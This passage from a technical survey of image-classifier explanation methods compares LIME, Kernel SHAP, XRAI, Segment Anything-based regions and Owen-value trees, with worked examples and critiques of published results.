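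When a border divides the shape unevenly, a region with only a few of the shape's pixels also gets as much credit as the region with the rest. The effect should be weaker in practice, because a real classifier usually tolerates the loss of a few pixels, but it is still a reason to distrust a high score for a region that only touches the edge of an object.

For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed coefficient λ and adds up the results, LIME gives region j

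$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar{\xi}_u)$$

where J_j is the set of pixels in the region, ξ_u is a pixel's original value and ξ̄_u is its value when hidden. A region therefore gets nothing if hiding it leaves its pixels unchanged, however large the λ values are. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed this on a handwritten digit with black as the masking colour, where an all-black region scored zero although the classifier's coefficients there were high.

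LIME's default settings have a serious problem because hiding a region may barely change it. Quickshift groups pixels of similar colour, and LIME then hides each group by painting it in its average colour, so the more uniform the group, the less the painting changes. A plain white wing against a blue sky could be the main evidence for "airplane" and still get almost no credit, because it looks almost the same after masking. *LIMEtree* (2020) makes the same criticism, and shows that using black instead of the average colour changes the explanation for a photograph of a husky, even with the same set of masks.

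### Adding up pixel attributions inside regions

If the analyst has access to the inside of the network, hundreds of masked images are unnecessary. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, start with *integrated gradients*, an attribution method for single pixels. It fades the photograph in from a plain baseline image x′, usually black, and at each stage measures the gradient, which is how fast the class score F changes with each pixel. The attribution of pixel i is its total change in value multiplied by the average gradient along the way:

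$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Over the whole image, the attributions add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. This property is called *completeness*.

Kapishnikov and colleagues concluded that a region's total attribution is more reliable than the attributions of its individual pixels. They built artificial classifiers for two-pixel images. Each classifier outputs 1 when both pixels have the value 127, and random values of at most 0.5 at the other points of a coarse grid, with a smooth surface in between. Both pixels are equally important at the peak, but integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them an attribution of zero, because the result depends on the scores along the path from the baseline. The sum of the two attributions doesn't have this problem, because completeness determines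 it.

Their method, XRAI, has these steps:

1. Divide the image six times with Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's graph merging, from fine to coarse, and drop regions smaller than 20 pixels.
2. Expand every region by 5 pixels, so that it includes both sides of its edges.
3. Compute integrated gradients from a black baseline and from a white one, and combine them.
4. Pick the region with the highest attribution per pixel, not counting pixels already picked.
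5. Repeat step 4 until the picked regions cover the image or none are left.

XRAI ranks regions by the order in which it picks them. Suppose a zebra's face covers 1,000 pixels with a total attribution of 0.30, and the whole animal covers 4,000 pixels with a total of 0.60. The face has 0.0003 per pixel and the animal 0.00015, so XRAI picks the face first. The rest of the animal then has 0.30 over 3,000 pixels, or 0.0001 per pixel. Because the regions overlap, a poor border at one segmentation setting does less damage.

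The white baseline is included because a black pixel gets no attribution when the baseline is black, since x_i − x′_i = 0. In a photograph of a black beetle, with the black baseline, attribution went to the bright background instead of the middle of the beetle. With both baselines, a pixel's distances from black and from white add up to the same total for every pixel.

To test the rankings, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred each ImageNet photograph and then sharpened it again, starting with the highest-ranked areas. They plotted the recovered share of the original class score against the size of the compressed image file. The table gives the area under this curve, where higher is better. Grad-CAM turns the activations of a late layer into a coarse heat map.

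| Method | ResNet50 | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.601 |
| Integrated gradients, black only | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Random ranking | 0.445 | 0.278 |

Grouping the pixels raises the score of the same attributions by 0.17 and 0.12. Part of that gain may come from the measure, because scattered sharp pixels compress badly, so a grainy ranking uses up file size faster than one made of solid patches. The paper claims that XRAI beats every other method, but it nearly ties with Grad-CAM on this measure. XRAI has a clearer lead in matching hand-drawn object outlines, though matching an outline doesn't show what the classifier used.

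Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME's coefficients are close to the region totals of integrated gradients, with the fully masked image as the baseline, if the classifier behaves almost linearly between that image and the original. They compared the top five regions from the two methods using the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either. On small 32 by 32 images, the index fell from 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer to 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On ImageNet photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43 for three standard networks, or two to three shared regions out of five. Choosing regions at random would give 0.05. The totals need about 20 gradient computations per image instead of LIME's 1,000 runs, but with agreement this low they are hardly a substitute for LIME on a large network.

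### Passing relevance back through a decoder

Apicella and colleagues object to LIME because it explains a surrogate model, which may not compute its output the way the classifier does. They instead extend the classifier so that its inputs are the units of the explanation. To do this, they use a *decoder*, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image.

For regions, the decoder is a single layer that adds up copies of the photograph, one per region, each with everything outside its region set to zero. The layer's inputs are the copies' multipliers, all equal to 1, so the sum restores the photograph. The researchers attach this layer to the front of the classifier, and the larger network takes one number per region and outputs class scores. They then apply layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the previous layer according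 to how much each contributed. The division repeats layer by layer until every region's multiplier has a share.

Since each pixel belongs to exactly one region, this last step essentially adds up the pixel relevances within each region. For a flat set of regions, the method is therefore similar to how XRAI totals pixel scores, but it scores the pixels differently. The decoder adds more when the units overlap or are not parts of the image.

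To get such units, Apicella and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on photographs of faces. The network learns to compress each image into ten numbers and to rebuild the image from them. The training favours numbers that each control a separate property. They attached the network's decoder to a classifier that labels faces as male or female, and traced the relevance back to the ten numbers. When they varied the two most relevant numbers, the hair in the rebuilt faces appeared to change in length and style. No mask over regions could isolate a property like hair length. In principle, the same method could handle Ribeiro and colleagues' sepia photographs if one of the numbers controlled tone.

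The decoder never rebuilds a photograph perfectly, so Apicella and colleagues add the missing difference back as a fixed image to give the classifier the exact original. Details in that fixed image, such as fine fur or a small watermark, have no number assigned to them, so they can't appear in the explanation. Someone also has to look at how the image changes as each number varies and decide what the number means, such as "hair length", and that judgement can be wrong.

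### Scoring an explanation

No one knows the correct attributions for a real classifier, so researchers measure an explanation's faithfulness indirectly. *Deletion* hides the regions one at a time, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and records the classifier's score at each step. The area under the resulting curve, called the deletion score, should be low because the classifier's score should drop as soon as the important regions are hidden. *Insertion* starts with a fully masked image and reveals the regions in the same order, so the area under its curve should be high.

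For the zebra photograph, with equal steps and straight lines between the points, three possible rankings score as follows:

| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, H, G | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.350 |
| H, S, G | 0.558 | 0.342 | 0.217 |
| G, H, S | 0.275 | 0.625 | −0.350 |

The ranking that matches the Shapley values scores best, but these scores depend only on the order of the regions. An explanation that gave the stripes 0.80 and the head 0.05 would score as well as the correct one.

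The *surrogate R²* measures how well the linear formula reproduces the classifier's scores on the masked images:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-\bar{f}\,\bigr)^2}$$

where f̄ is the average score. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The equal-weight surrogate for the zebra has an R² of 0.985.

*Rank consistency* measures how closely repeated runs agree on the order of the regions. LIME draws new random masks on each run, so its attributions vary even when the image, regions and classifier stay the same. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) average Spearman's rank correlation over every pair of runs. The correlation is 1 if two runs put the regions in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. If one run ranks the zebra's regions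 S, H, G and another ranks them S, G, H, the correlation is 0.5. A consistent method can still be wrong, since one that always ranked regions from left to right would score 1.

Relying on any one of these scores is risky. When Telnoff and colleagues applied LIME with quickshift regions to scanned documents, they got a deletion score of 0.073, which looks excellent on its own, but an insertion score of only 0.080. The classifier probably gave a low score to almost any partly hidden page, whichever regions LIME had ranked first. The explanations also fit poorly (R² of 0.39) and changed considerably from run to run (rank consistency of 0.43).

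The scores also give some idea of how much the choice between LIME and Kernel SHAP matters. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) explained the decisions of three CNNs on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 49 regions each. With coin-flip masks and at least 4,000 masked images per photograph, the difference between the insertion and deletion scores averaged 25.8% for LIME's formula, 24.0% for Kernel SHAP's, and 25.6% for a plain average of the classifier's score over the masked images where a region was visible. The near tie between LIME and the plain average makes sense, since Garreau and Mardaoui's formula implies that the two rank regions identically when all masks have equal weight.

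With only 50 masked images, the plain average still reached 16.0%, but LIME and Kernel SHAP both fell to 6.8%. Each regression has 50 unknowns here, one per region plus the intercept, so 50 scores leave no extra data to average out the noise.

### Masked images are unlike the training data

All of these methods except the gradient-based ones depend on scores for masked images, and so do insertion and deletion. The classifier may respond to the mask itself, for example to a hard grey border that looks like the edge of a road sign. The Shapley value's mathematical guarantees don't prevent this. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, Kernel SHAP is only as correct as the rule for filling in the hidden parts.

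Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, distinguish three rules for filling in hidden features. The features can take a fixed baseline value, random values drawn without regard to what is visible, or random values that fit what is visible. Only the last rule keeps the images realistic. Lundberg and Lee's definition also follows this rule, averaging the model's score over the values the hidden features could plausibly take. To make this practical, they assume that features are independent and the model is linear, so that filling the hidden features with fixed values gives the same result as averaging. Neither assumption holds for neural networks that classify photographs.

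Alkhatib and Lowry use a fixed baseline because it is simple and works with many attribution methods. Their method selects a set of superpixels that preserves the predicted class, with an error rate that the user chooses in advance. That error rate is guaranteed only when the rest of the image is set to the baseline, so it may not hold with a different background.

Kapishnikov and colleagues blur the hidden parts in their tests, which produces images that resemble photographs with a shallow focus. But blur preserves colour and rough shape. If the classifier recognises "lake" by a large blue area, blurring the lake hides almost nothing, so the region looks unimportant. In their results for ResNet50, sharpening random areas of a blurred photograph scored 0.445, which suggests that much of the evidence survives either the blur or a random selection of sharp pixels.

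*Inpainting* replaces the hidden part of an image with new content from a generative model. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) applies it to LIME in a variant called LIME-G, which differs from LIME only in how it fills the hidden regions. The images are more realistic, but the explanation also depends on a second network. Given a zebra with its head hidden, that network may well paint in another head, and hiding the head will then seem to have no effect on the classifier's output.

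Realistic filling can also give credit to regions that the classifier ignores. In the worked example, the grass has a Shapley value of 0. Suppose instead that a generative model fills the hidden area with something plausible given the visible part, and that zebras are more common on grassland than elsewhere. Revealing the grass then makes the generative model more likely to paint a zebra, which raises the average score. The grass gets a positive attribution even though the classifier never used it, so an analyst checking whether the classifier relies on the background would get the wrong answer. A grey mask may be better for that purpose, even though it produces unnatural images.

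Symmetric scores address the problem only in the evaluation. Pihlgren and Främling report that insertion and deletion scores can rank the same explanations differently when the fill changes, for example from a random colour to inpainting. The difference between the two scores is more reliable. If masking lowers the classifier's output by about the same amount whichever regions are hidden, both scores fall equally and the loss cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Subtraction does not remove effects that depend on which regions are hidden, such as when a mask happens to look like a road sign. If the explanation and the test use the same fill, an attribution that reflects the classifier's reaction to grey patches will pass because the test produces the same reaction.

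## How the choice of regions changes the explanation

LIME and Kernel SHAP score the regions the analyst gives them, so changing the borders can change the explanation of a decision. The effect is moderate in photographs, but in scanned documents it can determine whether a fault in the classifier ranks first or seventieth in the explanation.

### Which step matters most in photographs

Published masking methods usually combine a particular choice of regions, masks and formula, which makes it hard to tell why one outperforms another. To separate the effects of these choices, Pihlgren and Främling combined five formulas with different regions, masks and numbers of masked images. They tested more than 300 combinations on their 1,000 ImageNet photographs with AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which took close to a billion classifier runs. They rated each combination by the difference between its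 insertion and deletion scores.

The regions were either a 7 by 7 grid or SLIC superpixels grown from 49 centres, so the two sets differ mainly in shape. The masks had soft edges, fading from a fixed colour in the middle of a hidden region to the original picture around its border. Soft masks make it possible to score a single pixel by averaging the attributions of the regions that hide it, weighted by how strongly each one hides it. For example, if one region with an attribution of 0.40 hides a pixel at strength 0.75, and a neighbour with an attribution of 0.10 hides it at strength 0.25, the pixel's score is 0.325.

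The table gives average results in percent for the same three formulas as before: LIME's, Kernel SHAP's and the plain average of scores.

| Regions and scoring | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, one score per pixel | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, one score per pixel | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

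With one score per region, changing from the grid to SLIC adds between 2.2 and 2.9 points. Scoring by pixel adds about 2 points on the grid and less than 1 on SLIC. The three formulas never differ by more than 1.2 points within a row, and two ways of softening the masks gave almost identical results. Part of the gain from pixel scores may come from the test itself, which hides a tenth of the image at each step. When a step ends partway through a region whose pixels all have the same score, the choice of which ones to hide is arbitrary.

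The choice of masks had a larger effect than segmentation or smoothing, the two factors named in the paper's title. Kernel SHAP normally starts with masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything. In the runs with the most masked images, using these masks instead of coin flips lowered LIME's result from 25.8% to 18.2% and Kernel SHAP's from 24.0% to 18.8%. Hiding one region at a time gave 13.3%. Kernel SHAP's result probably fell because, with 49 regions, its first 8,000 masks all hide at most three regions or show at most three, while the insertion and deletion curves also include half-hidden pictures.

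### Scanned documents

Documents are a harder case because their meaning depends on text and layout, which superpixel methods don't use. Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories, and used LIME to explain its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, categories the model often confuses. They compared quickshift and SLIC with a 4 by 4 grid and with boxes that text-recognition software draws around each piece of text. They also tried combining the text boxes with a grid over the rest of the page.

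| Regions | Rank consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 by 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
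| Text boxes and 10 by 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20 by 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text swaps the deletion scores of quickshift and SLIC, and gives the 4 by 4 grid a deletion score of 0.389 instead of 0.126. The second error affects the argument, because Telnoff and colleagues use the high score as a sign that coarse squares mix evidence with background, and a score of 0.126 leaves much less to explain.

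Telnoff and colleagues conclude that explanations are more stable when the regions match the structure of the document. The grid does not fit this conclusion, because it has the highest consistency of all even though its squares cut through words and tables. But it has only 16 regions. In the last four rows, the text boxes stay the same while the background goes from 16 cells to 300, and consistency falls from 0.843 to 0.615. The number of regions therefore affects consistency apart from what the regions mean, and Telnoff and colleagues also found that consistency drops as the count rises.

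Dividing an image into more regions can make LIME's ranking of them less reliable, because each region's attribution gets smaller relative to the random error. If each region is hidden with probability 1/2 and all masked images are weighted equally, the random error in each LIME coefficient is about 2σ/√M, where M is the number of masked images and σ is the typical error of the surrogate's predictions. For σ = 0.2 and M = 1,000, this is 0.013. If a total attribution of 0.85 is spread evenly over 16 regions, each region gets 0.053, well above the error. If it is spread over 300 regions, each gets 0.003, and their order is mostly chance.

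If R² is calculated on the same masked images used for the fit, adding regions raises it. With 1,000 masked images, 300 regions that had no effect would still produce an R² of about 0.3. This could be why quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC but a much lower insertion score.

The insertion score of 0.764 for text boxes is also less impressive than it looks. The background belongs to no region in that setting, so it probably stays visible in every masked image. When the background is a single region that LIME can hide, insertion drops to 0.179 and deletion rises to 0.359. Reversing LIME's ranking of the regions would swap these two scores, so on average the reverse order would have scored better on both.

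### The printed code

Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry a printed identification code that differs by category. A classifier can use this code as a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the label's meaning. Earlier work cited by Telnoff and colleagues found that such codes affect 25% to 50% of predictions.

Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so an analyst who looked only at the top few regions would have missed the shortcut in those documents. They blame the size of the superpixels, which they say merge the code with the blank paper around it and dilute its score.

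Merging alone can't produce this result if contributions add up. According to *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), when groups do not overlap and together cover every feature, the natural score of a group is the sum of its members' scores. If the code contributes 0.40 and the blank paper around it contributes 0, a region that contains both gets 0.40. LIME does not divide by area, so including the blank paper does not lower the score. The region would lose its place only if the paper's contribution to the class were negative.

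Something else must push the code down the ranking, and there are at least three candidates:

- **Splitting.** A rank of 71 means that SLIC produced more than 70 regions on that page, and in one of the paper's own examples the code is spread over several. If the classifier needs the whole code, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula gives each of four pieces only 1/8 of the effect. If any piece is enough, hiding one changes little.
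- **Noise.** SLIC's rank consistency of 0.792 leaves room for a region to move many places between runs.
- **Interaction.** SLIC's masks turn about half the page black, background included, and the classifier may not respond to a code on such a page. An R² of 0.218 means that the additive formula misses 78% of the variation in the score.

Painting over the code on an otherwise complete page would show how much the classifier relies on it. Counting the superpixels that touch the code would test the first explanation. The sample also favours text boxes, since the 15 documents are those where the code ranked first with text boxes. A fair comparison would include pages where it ranked first with SLIC but not with text boxes. Even so, a user of LIME with SLIC would have overlooked the code in 10 of these documents.

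### Regions from Segment Anything

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, replace LIME's superpixels with regions from Segment Anything. Their method, DSEG-LIME, prompts Segment Anything with a 32 by 32 grid of points and drops regions smaller than 500 pixels. Where regions overlap, it keeps the larger one, so a car's doors stay part of the car. It then assigns any uncovered pixels to the nearest region and runs LIME as usual, with 256 masked images.

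The main test used 100 selected ImageNet photographs and EfficientNetB4, a CNN. Segment Anything produced about 21 regions per image, and Knab and colleagues adjusted the other methods to produce a similar number. Each explanation highlighted up to three regions. The table shows how many photographs kept their class when only the highlighted regions were visible, and how many lost it when those regions were hidden. The ratings, from 1 to 5, come from 87 online participants who judged explanations of 20 of the photographs.

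| Regions | Kept class | Lost class | Highlighted area | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 77 | 72 | 17% | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 15% | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 12% | 1.99 |
| Graph merging | 71 | 43 | 12% | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 12% | 2.59 |

Hiding the regions highlighted with Segment Anything changes the class far more often than with the other methods (second column). Hiding a larger area is more likely to change the class, but SLIC's explanations cover almost as much, and hiding them changes it about half as often, so area can't be the main reason. It matters more that Segment Anything's highlighted region tends to be the complete object. When SLIC cuts a dog into five pieces and the explanation highlights three, hiding those three leaves two that the classifier can still use.

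One result instead favors SLIC over Segment Anything. When Knab and colleagues hid regions in order of importance until the class changed, plain LIME with Segment Anything had an area under the curve of 1.12, worse than 0.81 with SLIC. With three modified versions of LIME, Segment Anything scored between 0.44 and 0.50, well ahead of SLIC. The four versions of LIME hardly differ on most other measures, so the poor score with plain LIME probably reflects a detail of the setup.

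Regions that cover whole objects can make an explanation too general. When a classifier labeled a photograph of a cross between a horse and a zebra "zebra", DSEG-LIME highlighted the entire animal, which doesn't explain much. An optional second round, which splits the top regions into parts and scores them again, picked out the zebra-like markings. But the more specific explanations captured less of the evidence. Across all 100 photographs, removing the highlighted regions changed the class in 45 cases after the second round, down from 72, and keeping only those regions preserved the class in 63, down from 77.

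Participants gave Segment Anything the top rating in 60% of cases, but this doesn't show that its regions are best, because they judged how well the explanation matched their intuition. A neat outline of a dog can look right even if the classifier relied on the lawn. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that intuitive explanations may not be faithful, and say that their method may do worse than ordinary superpixels where finding meaningful regions takes specialist knowledge.

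### Groups learned together with the classifier

Instead of choosing regions for a finished classifier, one can build a classifier that is a sum over groups. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, begin with a theoretical reason to prefer groups to single features. They measure how badly a list of contributions α predicts the effect of revealing a set of features S:

$$\Bigl|\,f(x_S)-f(0)-\sum_{G_i\subseteq S}\alpha_i\,\Bigr|$$

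Here f(x_S) is the true score with only S visible, f(0) is the score with everything hidden, and the sum runs over the groups G_i that lie completely inside S. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when two patches are both visible and 0 otherwise. If the patches have separate contributions a and b, the errors are |a| for the first patch alone, |b| for the second alone and |1 − a − b| for both. These errors add up to at least 1 for any a and b. If a single group contains both patches and has a contribution of 1, the error is 0 for every set.

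You et al. prove a lower bound on the total error of single-feature contributions when the score is the sum of two products that share a third of the features. In their calculations, the bound grows exponentially with the number of features. The number of feature sets over which the error is summed grows even faster, so the average error per set can still be small. With 30 features, giving every feature a contribution of zero produces a total error of 2,048 across about a billion sets.

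The companion theorem is more useful. If the score is a sum of m products, m groups are enough to bring the error to zero. The groups have to overlap when two products share features, but superpixels never overlap. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the groups. If the score were a single product of all the pixels, the only group would be the whole image.

Their Sum-of-Parts model learns its groups from class labels alone:

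1. A small network looks at the image and proposes up to 20 groups, each containing the top-scoring 20% of the image's patches. Groups can overlap.
2. An existing classifier, which stays unchanged, scores the image once per group with everything else hidden.
3. A second small network gives each group a weight, often zero.
4. The final score is the weighted sum of the group scores.

Because the model computes its answer this way, the weighted group scores account for that answer exactly. They do not explain the original classifier or what happens inside each group. Sum-of-Parts is also considerably less accurate than the original transformer, with an error rate of 26.7% compared with 9.7% on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. BagNet, an older model that sums over fixed patches, had an error rate of 50.1%, and keeping only the fifth of patches that LIME ranked highest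 gave 32.7%.

Accuracy stopped improving at about five groups, and the error rate was 6 percentage points higher with two groups than with five. You et al. also checked whether the first network was doing the classification itself and encoding the answer in the shape of the groups. A CNN given only the outlines of the groups predicted the class no better than chance. For one of the attribution methods they compared, the CNN's accuracy was 13.4%.

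The groups can also be regions found by a separate network. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) build a classifier whose score is a weighted sum over regions from Segment Anything. They tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, the model was right 71.3% of the time, against 68.7% when it treated the whole image as one region. The gap is small, given that repeated runs varied by about a point. In a separate check on 1,000 images, removing the background regions raised accuracy on the worst combination from 70.5% to 78.1%, so the model had still been using the background. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that when Segment Anything puts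 bird and water in the same region, the mistake carries over to the classifier.

### Groups that experts would draw

A radiologist reading an X-ray may need different pixel groups from those that suit a photograph of a dog. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely a set of groups matches the units that specialists use. Three of its six datasets contain images: chest X-rays, video frames of gallbladder surgery, and maps of the mass in the universe. For the X-rays and surgery frames, the benchmark compares the groups with outlines of anatomical structures. For the mass maps, cosmologists supplied a formula that rates each group by how well it isolates a dense cluster or an empty void.

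With outlines, each proposed group's score is its overlap with the best-matching expert group, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A pixel's score is the average over the proposed groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does, and the *FIXScore* is the average over all pixels. Suppose an expert divides a ten-pixel image into structures of four and six pixels. Proposing exactly those two groups gives a FIXScore of 1. Splitting the larger one in half lowers the score of its six pixels to 0.5 and the FIXScore to 0.7. Putting all ten pixels into one group gives 0.6. The score therefore falls when groups are too small or too large.

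Jin and colleagues report that the common ways of forming groups match the experts' groups poorly in all these fields. This mismatch is a problem for communication, but the FIXScore involves no classifier, so it doesn't measure whether a group corresponds to evidence that a classifier uses. For example, if a network recognised a disease by a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray, a perfect set of anatomical outlines would have no region for the stamp.

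### Choosing the number and kind of regions

Using more regions makes an explanation more specific but less stable, and it requires more classifier runs. With the same σ of 0.2 as before, it takes about 500 runs on masked images for a difference of 0.05 between two regions' attributions to be twice its random error. A difference of 0.005 takes about 50,000. By this estimate, a thousand runs are enough for 15 to 50 regions but not for a few hundred, unless a handful of them account for nearly all the evidence.

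The kind of region should depend on what the analyst suspects. Whole objects work well for checking whether a classifier relies on the animal or the background, but poorly for finding a small shortcut such as a watermark or printed code. DSEG-LIME, for example, has a minimum region size of 500 pixels, or about 22 by 22, so a smaller mark becomes part of a neighbouring region. Any feature the analyst suspects should have its own region, even if it has to be drawn by hand. A region may also rank high only because of where the borders fell, so it is worth repeating the explanation with different borders and then masking the top region directly.

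Starting with a few large regions and splitting only the high-scoring ones saves most of the runs, but it can miss evidence that cancels out. If one half of a region adds 0.30 to the score and the other half subtracts 0.30, the region scores 0 and never gets split.

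## Trees of regions, from the whole image down to pixels

LIME and Kernel SHAP can't correct a poor segmentation. Suppose SLIC puts a photographer's watermark and a piece of fence in the same superpixel, and that superpixel gets an attribution of 0.40. Running the classifier on more masked images makes this estimate more precise, but it can't show whether the watermark or the fence was responsible, because no mask hides one without the other. To find out, the analyst has to segment the image differently and run the method again.

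A tree of regions lets the analyst keep splitting. The whole image is at the top, and each region divides into smaller ones, down to single pixels or small blocks. The analyst starts with the largest regions and splits those with high attributions, which can separate the watermark from the fence without using many model runs on the sky. DSEG-LIME's optional second round does this for one extra level. A deeper tree needs a rule for dividing a region's attribution among its parts, usually the Owen value.

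### The Owen value

The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which regions could appear, while the *Owen value* uses only the orders that keep each group together. If a zebra's head and stripes form a group, the legs can appear only before both or after both.

This restriction can change the regions' values. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when the head, stripes and legs are all visible and 0 otherwise. Each region then has a Shapley value of 1/3, its chance of coming last in a random order. Grouping the head with the stripes rules out the two of the six possible orders that put the legs in the middle. Of the remaining four, two end with the legs, one with the head and one with the stripes. The Owen values are therefore 1/2 for the legs and 1/4 each for the head and stripes. If the analyst had grouped the stripes with the legs for the same classifier, the head would have received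 1/2 instead.

Grouping doesn't change the values when regions interact only in pairs, because each member of a pair comes first in half of the allowed orders, whatever the groups are. Only the head and stripes interacted in the earlier example, so they keep their values of 0.325 and 0.525 under any grouping.

For a binary tree, where every region splits into two, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, give a recursive formula that they had not found in earlier publications. Let T be a region and Q the part of the image outside T that is already visible. The value of a pixel i in T is

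$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1\ni i \text{ and } T_2\\[4pt]\dfrac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|} & \text{if } T \text{ does not split}\end{cases}$$

Here v is the classifier's score and |T| is the number of pixels in T. The calculation starts with T as the whole image and Q empty. At each split, it averages the results with the other half hidden and with it visible. If a region isn't split, the calculation divides the region's effect evenly among its pixels.

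For the zebra's head, the first split separates the legs from the head and stripes. With the legs hidden, the output is always 0, so the head adds nothing. With the legs visible, the head adds 0 if the stripes are hidden and 1 if they are visible, which averages to 1/2. The average of 0 and 1/2 is 1/4, as before.

A contributor to the SHAP library points out on GitHub that this value is strictly called the Winter value when the tree has several levels. Papers on image explanation generally call it the Owen value regardless of the number of levels.

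### What a tree costs

Splitting a region T for a given Q takes two runs of the classifier, one for each half. It leaves four smaller calculations, because each half has to be considered with the other hidden and with it visible. The number of runs for a balanced tree of depth d is therefore

$$a(d)=4\,a(d-1)+2=\tfrac23\,(4^d-1)$$

plus two for the complete image and the fully masked one. Rashid and colleagues print the closed form with d − 1 in the exponent, which would make the first split free, but the growth rate of 4^d is right.

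A balanced binary tree of depth d has n = 2^d leaves, so 4^d equals n². According to the documentation of SHAP's *Exact explainer*, the computation for Owen values on a balanced tree also grows as n², compared with 2ⁿ for Shapley values. For an image of 50,176 pixels, n² is still about 2.5 billion.

The quadratic running time depends on the tree being balanced. A leaf at depth d requires considering 2^d versions of Q, so a tree that removed one pixel at each level would take about as much computation as the ordinary Shapley value.

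Practical methods split regions until they reach a set number of model runs. Suppose a tree first divides a zebra photograph into animal and background, then the animal into head and stripes, and the background into grass and sky. As in the earlier example, the score is 0.05 with nothing visible, 0.30 with the head, 0.50 with the stripes and 0.90 with both. The background does not affect the score.

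1. Two runs give scores of 0.90 for the complete image and 0.05 for the masked one.
2. Two more split the image. The animal gets 0.85 and the background 0.
3. Four more split the animal, two with the background hidden and two with it visible. The head gets 0.325 and the stripes 0.525.

The explanation takes eight runs because the background stays in one piece. Scoring the full tree would take 12, and exact Shapley values for the four smallest regions would take 16.

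The number of versions of Q doubles at each level, so going deep in a larger tree takes many runs even along a single path. Following one path for eight levels takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 256 = 510 runs, and a ninth level would bring the total to 1,022. If every split halves the area, the region at the end of eight levels covers 1/256 of the image, or 14 by 14 pixels in a standard photograph. Splitting every region instead takes 682 runs for five levels, which gives 32 regions. With a typical budget of 1,000 runs, a tree's smallest regions are still much larger than single pixels, so it matters a lot whether the first few cuts fall in useful places.

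Rashid and colleagues write that their method always splits the region with the highest total attribution next, which puts the detail where the attribution is high. Their printed algorithm instead picks the calculation with the highest weight. Weights halve at every level, so this rule would work through the tree level by level and refine the sky as much as the zebra.

When the explainer reaches its limit on model evaluations, large regions keep credit that further splits would have divided among their parts. According to the documentation of SHAP's *Partition explainer*, this is acceptable for images, where it makes sense to credit a contiguous block as a whole.

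### Halving and quartering the image

The Partition Explainer is SHAP's implementation of Owen values on a tree. For images, it usually builds the tree by halving each rectangle across its longer side, regardless of what the picture shows. If a zebra stands in the middle, the first cut goes through its body and both halves contain part of the background. The method then needs many more cuts to isolate the animal, and each one takes more computation.

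Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, avoid most of the cost by making a strong assumption about the classifier. Their method, h-Shap, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into four quadrants.
2. Run the classifier on all 16 combinations of hidden and visible quadrants, and compute each quadrant's exact Shapley value.
3. Keep the quadrants whose value is above a threshold, and divide each of them into four.
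4. Score the new quadrants in the same way, with everything outside the region they came from hidden.
5. Stop at a minimum size chosen by the user, and give every region that is left the same attribution.

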